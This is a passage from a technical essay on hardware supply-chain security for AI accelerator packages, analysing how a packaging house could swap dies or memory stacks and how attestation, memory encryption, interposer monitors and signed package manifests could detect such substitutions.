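Leaving a package's internal links unprotected is reasonable if the attacker is a thief in a data centre, who would have to open a sealed package and risk damaging the silicon. It isn't reasonable if the attacker is the packaging house that builds those links. The packaging house handles the dies before the package is sealed, so it can tamper with them at no more risk to the silicon than in normal production. Nertney writes that vendors' checks give buyers confidence that nobody meaningfully modified the hardware in shipping without detection. For the H100, that is fair for the GPU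 die and its firmware, but the attestation he describes gives no such evidence about the memory stacks.

### What Blackwell and Rubin changed

NVIDIA's later generations extended the protected area to more GPUs. In the H100's multi-GPU mode, data crossed NVLink, the link between GPUs, unencrypted for speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a Blackwell system that encrypts both NVLink and PCIe, the link to the CPU. In that system, the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation checks pass. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents the Rubin rack as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their interconnects. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts "every bus".

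These accounts name only links between packages. Published descriptions contradict each other on whether NVIDIA also encrypts the HBM inside a Blackwell package. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100, a data-centre Blackwell part, introduces HBM encryption. *CloakLM* (2026) states that the HBM of both generations is access-controlled but holds data in plaintext, because encrypting every access would add too much overhead.

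*CloakLM* is probably right. It is the later paper, and the 2025 paper couldn't test its claim because no cloud provider yet offered a B100 in confidential mode. According to NVIDIA's release notes for its trusted-computing software, a different Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, does encrypt traffic to its external video memory. That memory is outside the GPU package, where a probe can reach the wires, so encrypting it fits NVIDIA's usual practice of treating the package as the boundary. The claim about the B100 may have come from this feature, but that is a guess. NVIDIA's promise to protect GPU "memory" on Rubin could mean either access control or encryption. A buyer who depends on the answer should get it from NVIDIA in writing.

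None of these accounts identifies which die holds the key in a two-die part, and the H100's main strength depends on that choice. If one die signs for both, the packaging house can replace the other without invalidating the signature, and half of the package's compute has no identity of its own. If each die has its own key and the attestation report carries both signatures, each identity stays tied to its die, but a verifier still needs to know that the two dies belong together. Rubin also has separate I/O chiplets, and putting the key in one of them would effectively make Rubin a security-chiplet design.

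A key in only one accelerator die identifies a smaller share of the package as the number of dies grows. In a package with eight accelerator dies, like AMD's MI455X, it would leave the dies that do seven eighths of the arithmetic unidentified.

Public accounts disagree about which of the H100's small security processors produces the attestation. An NVIDIA talk credited the Foundation Security Processor, while the company's patents point to SEC2. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't matter because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That holds for a single die, but if a designer put the two processors on different dies, the chain of trust would cross wires that the packaging house had joined.

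### On a separate security chiplet

A security chiplet puts the package's identity on a separate die from the ones that do the computing. A designer can use the same chiplet in many products and have a trusted fab make it on an older process. However, a dishonest packaging house can give a whole package a false identity by installing a small chiplet with a genuine certificate.

Williams and colleagues report that most root-of-trust proposals for 2.5D packages use a security chiplet as a central authority that authenticates the other chiplets. They object that an untrusted manufacturer could compromise the security chiplet itself. This objection has little force if the designer uses a trusted fab, which the chiplet's small size makes affordable. Their other objection, that the chiplet can monitor only the traffic the connecting network delivers to it, is harder to answer. A malicious die could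 behave properly towards the security chiplet but misbehave on links that the chiplet can't observe, and a Trojan in the network could hide traffic from it.

A designer could fix the blind spot by routing all traffic through the security chiplet. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) mentions this arrangement, with a passive interposer, as an alternative to its own design, but warns that it may limit bandwidth. The limit would be severe in an accelerator. VentureBeat reports about 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each Rubin GPU, plus 3.6 terabytes per second over NVLink, and a small die on an old process could not realistically carry that much traffic. The security chiplet in an accelerator would therefore have to be a supervisor on a slow control link, with the same limited view that Williams and colleagues criticise.

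NVIDIA already uses something similar outside the package. Nertney writes that NVIDIA added an external microcontroller in its Ampere generation to check the GPU's firmware. Gu and colleagues find that on H100 boards with this controller, both the controller and read-only code inside the GPU authenticate the first firmware to load. Someone who replaced the controller would still have to get false firmware past the GPU's own check.

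That arrangement is a better model for a security chiplet than a lone authority. If the compute dies work only with a particular security chiplet, and the chiplet signs only when particular compute dies are present, a packaging house has to defeat both checks. Someone has to decide which dies are the right ones, for instance by signing a manifest of the package.

### In an active interposer

In *2.5D Root of Trust: Secure System-Level Integration of Untrusted Chiplets*, Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) make the much more pessimistic assumption that every chiplet may already contain a Trojan. They put the network that joins the chiplets, and the circuits that supervise it, into an active interposer. A chiplet can then reach memory or another chiplet only through silicon that its maker didn't design.

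The central component is the transaction monitor, and there is one in front of each shared memory. It handles a request in four steps.

1. The interposer labels the request with an identifier. The label belongs to the port the chiplet is attached to, so a chiplet can't pass itself off as one at another port.
2. The monitor looks for an address rule that permits the request. Each rule contains a port identifier, a range of addresses, and a permission to read, write or both.
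3. If the request is a write, another unit compares the data with a list of restricted values. This can stop a chiplet from writing, say, a secret key into shared memory.
4. The monitor forwards a permitted request to the memory. It drops anything else, returns a generic error, and alerts a trusted processor core in the interposer, which manages the rules.

A request to perform operation *op* at address *a* from port *i* passes the address check only if there is a rule (*i*, *R*, *P*) where *a* is in the range *R* and *op* is among the permissions *P*. Refusals take as long as approvals, so a Trojan can't use timing to find out which regions are in use.

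Nabeel and colleagues tested this in hardware simulation on a 64-core system of four chiplets, each with 16 very small ARM cores. The address check added no delay, and the data check added one clock cycle to the writes it applied to. The design prevents impersonation and eavesdropping between chiplets by construction, provided all the traffic goes through the interposer.

However, the identifier in step 1 names a position rather than a particular die, so whatever the packaging house solders to port 3 becomes component 3, with component 3's permissions. The monitors would stop a substituted die from reading memory outside its allotted range, but they wouldn't detect the substitution. Nabeel and colleagues never intended them to, since their scheme requires no assurance about the chiplets. Williams and colleagues leave secure boot to future work, so the design doesn't yet measure firmware either.

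#### The performance and area figures

The figures in the 2026 review by Williams and colleagues come from an extended version of the design. Transaction monitors can't interpret cache-coherence traffic, so the extension adds coherence message checkers. One type sits where messages enter the interposer's network and halts the system if a chiplet requests memory it isn't authorized to access. Another sits at the memory controllers and keeps broadcast messages from reaching chiplets that shouldn't receive them.

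The message checkers reduced performance by about 4% on average in single-core runs of SPEC 2006, a set of general-purpose processor benchmarks, on a 64-core system. Programs with heavy coherence traffic lost more. The 4% figure does not apply to the 2020 monitors.

The designers reduced total silicon by 18.5% by moving the on-chip network and the voltage regulators out of the chiplets and into the interposer. The security circuits themselves take up extra area. Logic fills only 2.68% of the interposer, which keeps the yield acceptable because a defect in an empty region usually does no harm. The secured design also used 3.2% less power than an unsecured one on a passive interposer.

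None of this was measured on anything like an AI accelerator. As a rough estimate, a Rubin GPU that reads its memory at 22 terabytes per second in 64-byte pieces makes about 340 billion requests per second. Handling them would take about 340 monitors, each processing one request per cycle at 1 gigahertz. That number isn't absurd, but a 64-core simulation gives little evidence of how much power the monitors would use or how much delay they would add.

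Such monitors may be more practical in AMD's MI455X, where the accelerator dies sit on active fabric and cache dies that presumably already carry much of their traffic. However, TSMC also makes those base dies, so putting the monitors there would give up the independence the scheme was meant to provide.

#### Whether a trusted interposer fab and packaging house are realistic

Nabeel and colleagues say their approach requires trusted parties to design and make the interposer, and assembly to take place in a trusted environment. They suggest in-house or certified domestic packaging.

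The requirement for a trusted fab is plausible at small volume. The interposer can use an older process, which many countries have, and the 2020 paper is aimed at government agencies that build a small number of large systems. The requirement is harder to meet for accelerators, whose makers already compete for packaging capacity at one foundry. A trusted fab would have to supply very large interposers at a rate that matches that foundry's output. The older process also helps an attacker, because a fab that could make the genuine interposer could also make an imitation without the monitors. There is no obvious way to detect the substitution in the finished part unless the interposer holds its own key or someone measures it with a scheme such as *InterPUF*.

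The interposer design requires trusted packaging, which largely excludes the threat that matters here, a die swap during assembly. It protects well against the remaining threat, Trojans in chiplets from untrusted foundries. The design therefore makes sense for an agency that buys unknown chiplets and assembles them itself. The accelerator industry has nearly the reverse arrangement, in which one company designs the compute dies and an outside company joins them.

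A designer could still use part of the idea by choosing an interposer from a trusted fab, with a key enrolled before shipment. This would give the package a component that the packaging house didn't make and can't easily copy, although the house could still place the wrong die on it.

### On a protection die bonded to the compute die

On 12 November 2026, AMD announced commercial tamper-resistant Versal devices with a protection die. According to the press release in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, the protection die is full of sensors and bonded to the main compute die, covering its entire back. It detects physical attacks, and the device will not boot if someone removes the protection die or tampers with it.

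The back of a die needs protection because laboratory equipment can observe circuits through it. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026), a security notice from September, concerns such an attack on an older family of its programmable chips. AMD responded that unrestricted access to the back of the die with specialised failure-analysis equipment is outside the threat model for those chips. It advised worried customers to use tamper-evident enclosures or coatings. The new devices build that protection into the package.

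AMD's tamper-resistant Versal chips combine processors with programmable logic and are not data-centre accelerators. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists their target markets as defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and finance. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028, so outside researchers have had no finished device to attack.

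Whether the protection die can stop a packaging house from substituting the compute die depends on how and when the two are paired. AMD doesn't explain this step in the press release. The two dies might exchange keys, or the compute die might only sense certain electrical properties of the protection die, which would be easier to imitate. Either way, pairing specific dies probably has to happen around the time of bonding or later, when the company that bonds them has custody. If that company fits the wrong compute die and then pairs it, the protection die will protect the wrong die. A designer could reduce this risk by enrolling both dies at wafer test and authorising only pairings on its own list.

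The protection die also covers only the die beneath it, so it wouldn't detect a swapped memory stack or compute die elsewhere on the interposer. Scaling it up would be difficult because a large accelerator loses most of its heat through the back of its compute dies, and the protection die would obstruct that heat flow.

Still, this placement can prevent booting, which, like active metering, works even against an owner who never intends to attest. In their basic forms, the other three placements only produce a report or an error message that someone has to act on.

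Each tamper-resistant device in the product range has a standard counterpart with a compatible footprint, so that customers can begin designing early. This creates a small substitution problem, because a dishonest supplier could put the cheaper standard part on a board meant for the protected one. To detect the swap, a buyer would need an identity check that distinguishes the two models.

### What identifies a memory stack

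Every placement so far leaves the memory largely unidentified. An HBM stack normally has a device-ID register, readable through its test port, that holds unsigned values such as the manufacturer and a serial number. The compute die could read these values at start-up and include them in its signed report with almost no overhead.

Listing the memory stacks' serial numbers in the report would be worthwhile even without a signature. Each genuine stack has its own serial number, which a packaging house has no ordinary means of changing. The list would therefore expose the easiest memory swap, one genuine stack for another, if the verifier knew which numbers to expect. A malicious stack, however, could return any number its designer chose.

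Some HBM4 stacks could prove their identity in the same way a compute die does. In earlier generations, memory makers built the base die on their own memory processes, but for HBM4 some have moved it to a logic process, in SK Hynix's case at TSMC. A logic base die has room for a fused key and a circuit that answers challenges. A base die tailored to one customer would also be harder to replace with a stock part.

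An attacker could use the same space. A foundry that makes the base die could add a Trojan to it, and the memory maker would unknowingly stack its memory on the altered die. The attacker would then not need the cooperation of a company with stacking equipment, which a malicious memory stack otherwise requires. If TSMC makes the base die and the compute die and also joins them, the customer relies on one company for all three steps.

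A signature from the base die would also not authenticate the memory dies above it. One base die may carry twelve memory dies, all chosen by the memory maker. Substitution and tampering are therefore concerns inside the stack as well as in the package, though the stakes are lower because a memory die acts only on commands from the base die and the compute die.

### What encryption and integrity checks would stop

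A designer can instead assume that the memory is hostile and protect the data. Yang and Jog describe the usual method in CPUs. The processor keeps a secret key *k* and gives each small block of memory an initialization vector, *IV*, a number that changes with every write. It sends the memory only the ciphertext *c* = *m* ⊕ AES(*k*, *IV*), where *m* is the plaintext and ⊕ flips each bit of *m* wherever AES(*k*, *IV*) has a 1.

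This kind of encryption hides the data but doesn't protect it from change. If the memory flips a bit of *c*, the same bit of *m* flips on decryption, and the processor doesn't detect the change. The processor therefore also stores a message authentication code, a short tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that no longer matches the block if the block is changed.

A hostile memory can still return an old block with its old tag and *IV*, all of which were once valid. To detect this, the processor arranges the *IV*s in an integrity tree, where each level authenticates the one below, and keeps the top of the tree on its own die. An old block then does not match the current tree.

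| What the memory stack does | Encryption alone | With authentication codes | With codes and an integrity tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies data | Contents stay hidden | Contents stay hidden | Contents stay hidden |
| Changes data | No detection | Detection | Detection |
| Returns old data | No detection | No detection | Detection |
| Works normally but is a different genuine stack | No detection | No detection | No detection |

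As the last row shows, cryptography doesn't identify the stack, because a genuine stack of another make stores ciphertext just as well as the intended one. Full protection makes the stack's identity matter much less for security, since a hostile stack can do little except fail. Tracing where the parts came from still requires the serial numbers.

Ordinary error-correcting codes cannot replace authentication codes. Nabeel and colleagues suggest an optional check in which the interposer stores four check bits for every byte in a separate, trusted memory. Four bits have 16 possible values and a byte has 256, so on average 16 bytes share the same check bits. A faulty memory is unlikely to return a wrong byte with matching check bits, at least when only one or two bits are wrong, but a malicious memory with the code built in can do so every time.

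AMD has designed for more of these threats at the board level. According to ServeTheHome's coverage of AMD's Hot Chips 2026 talk on Versal Premium Gen 2, the threat model includes device substitution and taps on memory wiring, and the defences include encrypted memory and rolling counters. Researchers have published physical attacks on protected server memory, so a reviewer needs more than a data sheet's statement that memory is encrypted.

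Some GPU researchers instead propose storing more secrets in HBM. Yang and Jog would keep a bank of *IV*s there to speed up transfers between CPU and GPU, and in simulation their design ran 2.22 times as fast as the standard confidential mode on average. They explicitly assume that HBM is secure. If it weren't, a malicious stack might be able to replay an old *IV* and so weaken the encryption on the CPU-GPU link, which lies outside the package. Two messages encrypted with the same key and *IV* satisfy *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂, which can reveal a good deal about both.

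### The cost at terabytes per second

*CloakLM* calls the overhead of encrypting HBM prohibitive but does not measure it. A simple calculation suggests that this overstates the overhead of encryption alone. AES works on 16-byte blocks, so a hardware engine that finishes one block per cycle at 2 gigahertz processes 32 gigabytes per second. At that rate, each Rubin GPU would need about 690 engines to cover its HBM bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second. The whole rack would need about 50,000, based on the total memory bandwidth of 1.6 petabytes per second given in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*.

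That takes significant area and power, but it isn't impossible on dies as large as a scanner can print. The RTX PRO 6000 already encrypts traffic to a memory system that delivers more than a terabyte per second. Software encryption is far too slow. Yang and Jog measured 1.3 gigabytes per second for the CPU encryption in NVIDIA's current driver, about 1/17,000 of the required rate.

Integrity protection has more overhead because its tags and counters take up memory. Yang and Jog cite Intel's SGX, an earlier scheme for protecting CPU memory, which reserves 25% of its protected memory for them. The same share of a Rubin GPU's 288 gigabytes would be 72 gigabytes, and that memory is the most expensive component in the package after the compute dies. Each memory access would also have to fetch some of the tags and counters, which would leave less bandwidth for the customer's workload.

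Larger blocks would reduce the overhead. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes adds 12.5%, while the same tag for every 512 bytes adds about 1.6%. AI workloads often read long runs of data, so they may tolerate large blocks better than general-purpose programs do. Small reads would be less efficient, because the GPU has to fetch a whole block to check any part of it.

A designer who can't accept even that could protect only the firmware. On the H100, according to Gu and colleagues, the start-up code copies the main control firmware into the GPU's device memory and checks its signature there. Nertney adds that hardware prevents anyone from modifying firmware after it loads. This lock can stop software from changing the instructions, but not a malicious memory stack. Authentication codes and counters for that region alone would cover a tiny fraction of the H100's 80 gigabytes and of its traffic.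 They would protect the code behind the part's signed reports but leave the customer's model and data exposed to a malicious stack.

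## Giving the package an identity of its own

A die's certificate describes only that die. The maker may issue it before the packaging house receives the die, and it stays valid whatever the packaging house later puts beside the die. For instance, NVIDIA's certificate for an H100 die would still verify in a package with the wrong memory.

A verifier therefore needs a certificate for the combination. A package identity is a verifiable statement of which dies share one package. Its natural form is a signed manifest, a parts list with one line for each position on the interposer:

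*M* = (*s*, *v*, *I*, *L*₁, …, *L*ₖ), where each line is *L*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ).

Here *s* is the package's serial number, *v* is the manifest version, and *I* contains details of the interposer, such as its design revision and the wafer it came from. Each line gives a position *p*, a type and grade *t*, and an identifier *x*, which is a hash of the public key for a die with a key, a serial number for a memory stack without one, and the word "blank" for a filler die. A trusted party signs *M*. The verifier accepts the package if that signature is valid and every die with a key answers a fresh challenge using the key identified on its line.

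Public descriptions of Rubin and the MI455X don't mention a manifest of this kind, though most of the components for one exist.

### From enrolment to boot

| Step | Who should sign | What follows if the packaging house signs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol each die before assembly | The designer for logic dies, the memory maker for its stacks | It can enrol keys that no genuine die holds |
| Read the dies after assembly | Each die with a key, over a random number from the designer | It can invent the readings |
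| Compare the readings with the enrolment records and the order | The designer or an outside auditor | It can approve its own substitutions |
| Sign the manifest | The designer, ideally with an auditor as second signer | It can give any package a valid identity |
| Lock the manifest to the root of trust | The designer, whose signature the root of trust checks first | It can lock in a false manifest |
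| Recheck at every boot | The root of trust and each other die with a key | It can fake the result only if it controls the root of trust or a listed key |

Enrolment needs protection even when the die generates its own key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open-source root-of-trust block that creates a key pair during manufacture and sends out a certificate request. The specification describes how someone between the die and the certificate authority could submit a different request and receive a genuine certificate for their own key. Version 2.0 added integrity protection for these requests. The specification also tells vendors to consider whether the equipment that loads secrets could load the same one into several devices.

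Enrolling at wafer sort keeps enrollment away from an outside assembly company. This helps less when the foundry does its own packaging, because one company then does both.

Wafer sort doesn't measure performance, so a die's certificate can list its working cores but perhaps not its speed. The manifest therefore gives little protection against a dishonest packaging house that substitutes a slower die of the right type, unless another party runs the speed test.

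The designer's server should choose the random numbers for the readings after assembly and send them through the tester. The tester can then block an answer from a die that has a key, but can't forge one. It could still forge the memory serial numbers unless the root-of-trust die reads them itself and signs the result. A passive interposer can't answer anything, so its entry is a record from its maker.

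Most of the protection against swaps comes from checking the die readings against existing records. Any swap at the packaging house happens while the dies are loose, before anyone reads them, so a manifest that only copied the readings would accurately list the wrong parts. The designer could fix the pairings in advance and tell the house which individual dies to join, but this strict rule would slow a production line that takes the next good die from a tray. A looser rule accepts any combination in which every die is on the enrolment list, has the type and grade in the order, and appears in no earlier manifest.

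A verifier that requires a manifest will also reject unreported packages, which have none, even if their dies have valid certificates from wafer sort.

If the designer signs from its own premises, a lost network connection can stop the packaging line, so the designer may be tempted to install the signing equipment at the packaging house. Equipment installed there should enforce the comparison rules itself and log every signature somewhere the house can't edit. The packaging house can add its own signature as a statement of custody, but that signature should never be enough by itself.

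The root-of-trust die can lock the manifest by checking the designer's signature and then burning a hash of *M* into its fuses. Without the signature check, the fused hash would show only that somebody chose a manifest. The recheck at boot then catches a different kind of fraud from the one the comparison catches. In this fraud, the house connects the tester to genuine dies elsewhere on the test floor, obtains a manifest for them, and ships a package that doesn't contain them.

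### What DICE, SPDM and Caliptra provide

DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a method of deriving a device's keys in layers. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024) explains how to attest with it. Each layer of firmware measures the next one before handing over control, and signs evidence about it. Caliptra derives its firmware keys in roughly this form:

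*c*ᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(*c*ᵢ, *H*(layer *i* + 1)),

where *c*ᵢ is the secret of layer *i*, *H* is a hash function and HMAC is a hash that also takes a key. If any layer changes, every later secret changes too.

A designer could treat the manifest as one more layer and derive a package key from its hash, *H*(*M*), so that replacing the manifest would change the key. But swapping a die does not change the manifest, so the root of trust still has to challenge the dies before it releases the key.

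DICE does cover devices with several components. In one arrangement, each component produces its own evidence, and a lead component, the composite attester, forwards it all to a remote verifier. In another, a local verifier inside the device checks the evidence and reports only the result. An assurer should prefer the composite arrangement for a package, because the remote verifier can then check every die's signature. With a local verifier, the remote party receives only one signature and relies entirely on the die that produced it.

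In its architecture, the Trusted Computing Group leaves the protection of messages inside the device to the implementer and accepts that some components can't attest at all. For these, a supply-chain company can sign "endorsed values", which are claims with no matching evidence from the device. These could include the interposer record and the serial number of a memory stack that nobody can read. The group also acknowledges that attestation ultimately depends on trustworthy manufacturing, established through audits and physical security. For a package, that includes the packaging house's work.

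DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2023) defines messages for a signed challenge and for requesting measurements. The root-of-trust die could use SPDM first to challenge its neighbours across the interposer and then to answer the outside verifier. However, the vendor decides which dies take part and what each one measures, so AMD's statement that the MI455X supports SPDM doesn't establish that its report covers more than one die.

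Caliptra is close to a ready-made way to give each die its own key. The CHIPS Alliance gives its size as about a quarter of a square millimetre, or 0.03% of the largest die a scanner can print, so saving area is a poor reason to leave a large compute die without a key. The Alliance also lists commitments from Google and Microsoft to use it in their own cloud chips and from AMD to use it in server products.

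The specification covers only one system on chip, though. It excludes testing and initialization by an outside assembly company, as well as attacks that open the package, so the vendor has to handle the packaging house's part of the job. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, the companion firmware, includes SPDM-based attestation but leaves chipmakers to write their own root-of-trust applications, which would include a program that challenges the neighbouring dies and checks a manifest.

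Before its main firmware runs, Caliptra can store at most eight measurements. If the chip exceeds that number, attestation has to stay off until the next full reset. Storing eight memory serial numbers separately at that stage would use the entire allowance, but a designer can hash them together into one measurement instead.

### What UCIe adds, and where it stops

UCIe treats the package as a system more than the other three do. Version 2.0 added a management network that runs across the chiplets. An element called the management director discovers and configures the others on the network, and Das Sharma describes it as the root of trust for manageability. But all of this is optional, so a package can comply with UCIe 2.0 or 3.0 without a director. A company that designs all its own dies can also use a private link instead of UCIe.

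In *From Discovery To High-Speed Delivery*, Negi and Dixit explain that discovery has to identify each management element and assign it a unique chiplet ID. That ID works as a network address. Discovery doesn't authenticate anything by itself, so a substituted die that follows the protocol would presumably receive an ID too.

*Software Manageability & Security* (2023), a conference tutorial from the UCIe Consortium, lists counterfeit chiplets among the threats. It calls for an "anchor die" with the main root of trust, which measures and attests the chiplets, and a smaller "RoT-Lite" in every chiplet. It also rules out protocols complex enough to need a processor in each chiplet, which limits how much cryptography a small chiplet can be expected to do.

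A later change notice turns part of this into a specification. According to the UCIe Consortium's *Specifications* page, each chiplet gets a hardened block called a Chiplet Trust Agent, which a Security Director uses to verify that the chiplet is in its expected state. The states correspond to stages of the chiplet's life, from manufacturing and integration through field operation to failure analysis and end of life. The notice aligns the scheme with DICE.

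The check uses symmetric keys, so the director and the chiplet hold the same secret or can derive it. This saves circuitry but makes the check less useful to a remote verifier. If the director sends a random number *n* and the chiplet returns HMAC(*k*, *n* ‖ state), the director can confirm that something with *k* computed the response. A remote verifier can't rule out that the director computed it, because the director also has *k*. The remote verifier therefore has to trust the director, as with a local verifier in DICE.

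The summary doesn't specify who installs *k*. If the packaging house installs *k* after assembly, it can pair the director with whatever chiplet it fitted. The summary also doesn't mention a signed inventory of the package. "Expected state" could be a step towards one, but a chiplet can be in the expected state even when it is in the wrong package.

UCIe 4.0, released in November 2026, adds "trusted chiplet reporting" and protected management communications, according to the press release *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration with UCIe 4.0* in Design & Reuse. This is probably the same mechanism, now part of the main standard. UCIe 4.0 is too new to be in the accelerators on sale today.

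*Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, a Rambus article in Semiconductor Engineering, names chiplet substitution as a threat and proposes that one main security chiplet make the final decision to accept or reject the others, using approved certificate authorities, revocation data, and allow and deny rules. Rambus has an interest in this architecture because it sells root-of-trust designs for both the main chiplet and the smaller ones. Its distinction between having an identity and being trusted is still correct, and a manifest is in effect a very narrow allow rule that accepts one particular die in each position.

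### A package with eleven parts and three keys

Suppose a package has two compute dies, C1 and C2, an I/O die D, and eight memory stacks. The three logic dies hold keys, and D is the root of trust. The stacks have readable serial numbers but no keys. The manifest has eleven lines and an interposer record.

At each boot, D sends C1 and C2 each a random number and checks their signatures against the manifest. It also reads the eight serial numbers and compares them with the manifest, then includes the results and *H*(*M*) in its signed report. The outside verifier authenticates D and checks the designer's signature on *M*.

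| Change | Does the scheme catch it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die with too few working cores | Yes, before signing | The die's certificate doesn't match the order |
| Compute die of a slower speed grade | Only with a reliable speed test | Wafer sort doesn't establish the speed |
| I/O die enrolled for another product | Yes, before signing | The designer's server finds the wrong type in that position |
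| C1 exchanged for a die from another package after signing | Yes, at boot | The new die doesn't have the key on C1's line |
| C1 and C2 in each other's places | Only if D has a separate link to each | A key identifies a die but not its position |
| One genuine memory stack for another, before signing | Only if the order names the stacks or their maker | The readings describe the new stack correctly |
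| One genuine memory stack for another, after signing | Yes, at boot | The serial number is different |
| Malicious memory stack with a copied serial number | No | Anyone can copy a number |
| Altered interposer wiring | No | Nothing measures the interposer |
| Extra die | No | The manifest has no line for it |
| Package missing from the house's reports | Yes, if the verifier demands a manifest | The designer never signed one |

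A manifest works best against the I/O die from another product and the unreported package, the two most harmful changes that a packaging house could make alone. Most of the changes it misses need help from a foundry, an interposer maker or a memory maker. A manifest is therefore well worth having, even though eight of the eleven parts are identified only by number.

Keys in the memory stacks would protect against the attack in the table's copied-number row, provided the attacker couldn't steal a key or get a false one certified. They would not protect against the attacks in the rows on wiring and extra dies.

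### Relayed answers

A correct answer to a challenge proves only that the key is reachable, not that the die holding it is in the expected position or does the computing. In the example, an attacker could put a false die where C1 belongs and hide the genuine C1 elsewhere in the package. The false die forwards D's challenge to C1 and passes the signature back. Every check then succeeds without the attacker having to extract a key.

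This attack is expensive because it requires a false compute die, a place for the genuine one, and wiring between them. A simpler version leaves C1 in place, responding normally, while an additional die does part of the computation. An inventory would then identify the expected dies correctly but understate the package's computing power.

In a chiplet network, it looks normal for one chiplet to forward another's messages. Negi and Dixit describe management messages that cross several chiplets on the way to their destination, and some chiplets can't be reached from the package's pins, so their answers always arrive through a neighbour. *Driving the Future of Automotive Compute with UCIe* (Chavali and Sousa, 2026) presents a partial remedy in UCIe 3.0. The new version extends the reach of the slow control link from 25 to 100 millimetres, enough to connect the director directly to each chiplet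 in a star. This removes the chiplets in between, but the die at the far end of the wire could still be false, and the wire runs through a package that the assembly house put together.

Timing an ordinary signature wouldn't expose the relay either. A detour of a few centimetres adds about a nanosecond of wire delay, plus the forwarding circuit's own delay. A small security block might take a millisecond to compute a signature, and normal variation in that time would hide the extra delay.

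A stronger defence is the "identity-bound sessions" that Rambus argues for, in which two dies authenticate each other and then protect their traffic with keys from that exchange. If this covers the workload and not just the control messages, the false die can't read the work that D sends to C1 and would have to pass everything through the genuine die. The overhead depends on the link. A link with the bandwidth of Rubin's NVLink would need about 110 encryption engines, far fewer than the memory would need. C1 could still hand decrypted work to another die if its design or firmware allows it.

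### Silent dies

The boot check verifies that the right die responds for each line of the manifest. It does not verify that every die in the package is listed, so it will not detect an added die that stays silent.

UCIe discovery has the same limit, because it finds only elements that respond to the protocol. Even a legitimate chiplet can be invisible to the director if it lacks the optional management features. Adding more keys doesn't help, since a key can only prove that something is present.

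The manifest can at least give an inspector a count to check, provided it lists every piece of silicon, including bridge dies in the interposer and blank filler dies. A package diagram in the UCIe Consortium's tutorial shows several "structural dummy" pieces around the working chiplets. If the manifest left these out, an inspector who found one in an image couldn't tell whether it belonged there. Listing each blank with its position means that any unlisted piece of silicon needs an explanation. A working die disguised as a listed blank would still match the count, so the inspector also has to check what the blanks are.

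### Rework and revocation

A package can also change for legitimate reasons. If the packaging house replaces a faulty die before the designer signs, the scheme needs no special rule, but the designer should mark the removed die's key as retired and ask for the die back. Otherwise the house can report working dies as faulty and keep them, along with their valid certificates. Once the package is sealed, the maker is more likely to switch off a failing memory stack or some damaged cores and sell the part at a lower grade than to replace a die.

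Correcting the manifest requires a new one with a higher version number *v*. The root of trust should keep the lowest acceptable version in its fuses, so that nobody can reinstall an old manifest. If the fuses held a fixed hash of the manifest instead, no correction would be possible unless the designer had reserved space for later hashes. The manifest should not include firmware versions, because the measurement *m* already covers them and each firmware update would require a new signature for every package in the field.

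Returned parts need extra care because the maker may reopen test and debug modes to examine them. Caliptra mixes the debug state into its firmware keys and records it in a certificate, and DICE has a flag for it. A verifier should reject the package if any listed die, not just the root-of-trust die, reports that debug is open.

If a die's key leaks, the designer can revoke its certificate, but nobody can replace the die, so the whole package then fails the check because of that one certificate. Caliptra's factory key can't be renewed, and its certificate doesn't expire until the end of 9999, so revocation is the only way to end its validity. The CHIPS Alliance recommends that vendors run a server where verifiers can check whether a factory certificate is still valid. Under DICE, a revocation entry can also list the measurements that are no longer trustworthy, which helps a verifier distinguish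 a withdrawn firmware version from a stolen key.

Caliptra lets an owner burn fresh random data into one of two 16-byte fuse slots on delivery, and the die derives a new key from that data. Someone who copied the factory secret earlier, perhaps at the packaging house, can't compute the new key. That person could still try to register a false key during onboarding, so the owner needs another way to confirm at that point that the key comes from the device in hand. The method also doesn't protect against someone who reads the fuses later, for example while the part is away for repair.

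These owner keys have no general revocation service, so the CHIPS Alliance advises owners to keep a list of the keys they accept or to revoke a certificate authority higher in the chain. For a package, that list could be a second manifest, signed by the owner, with the new key of each die. This would defeat attacks that use copied factory keys, but the manifest would list whatever dies were in the package on delivery, even a substitute that the designer had missed.

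A leak of the manifest-signing key would be far worse, because the thief could give any combination of dies a valid identity. The designer would have to revoke the key and re-sign the manifest of every genuine package. To identify those packages, it would need a log of past manifests that no one can alter. Using a separate signing key for each packaging plant, and replacing it every few months, would limit how many packages a single leak affects.

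## Checking each chiplet with a cryptographic protocol

A manifest lists the dies that belong in a package, but something in the package still has to check them. In the example with eleven parts, the I/O die ran the checks, so everyone relied heavily on it. Researchers have designed protocols that assign the checks to a dedicated security chiplet, to a die from the company that ordered the package, or to several dies at once. The protocols differ mostly in whom a buyer has to trust.

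### Relying on a security chiplet or the test port

Most of this research assumes that a company buys chiplets on an open market. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida told an industry seminar that such a buyer has "very limited ability to perform security and trust verification" (Edwards, 2021, *Chiplets may have to prove themselves for secure operation*). He and his co-authors later proposed putting a security module in the package. *Advancing Trustworthiness in System-in-Package* (Sami, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this module as the root of trust. *PQC-HI* (Ul Islam Sami, Zamiri Azar and colleagues, 2024) presents a design for chiplet authentication and key exchange with post-quantum cryptography, whose algorithms are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

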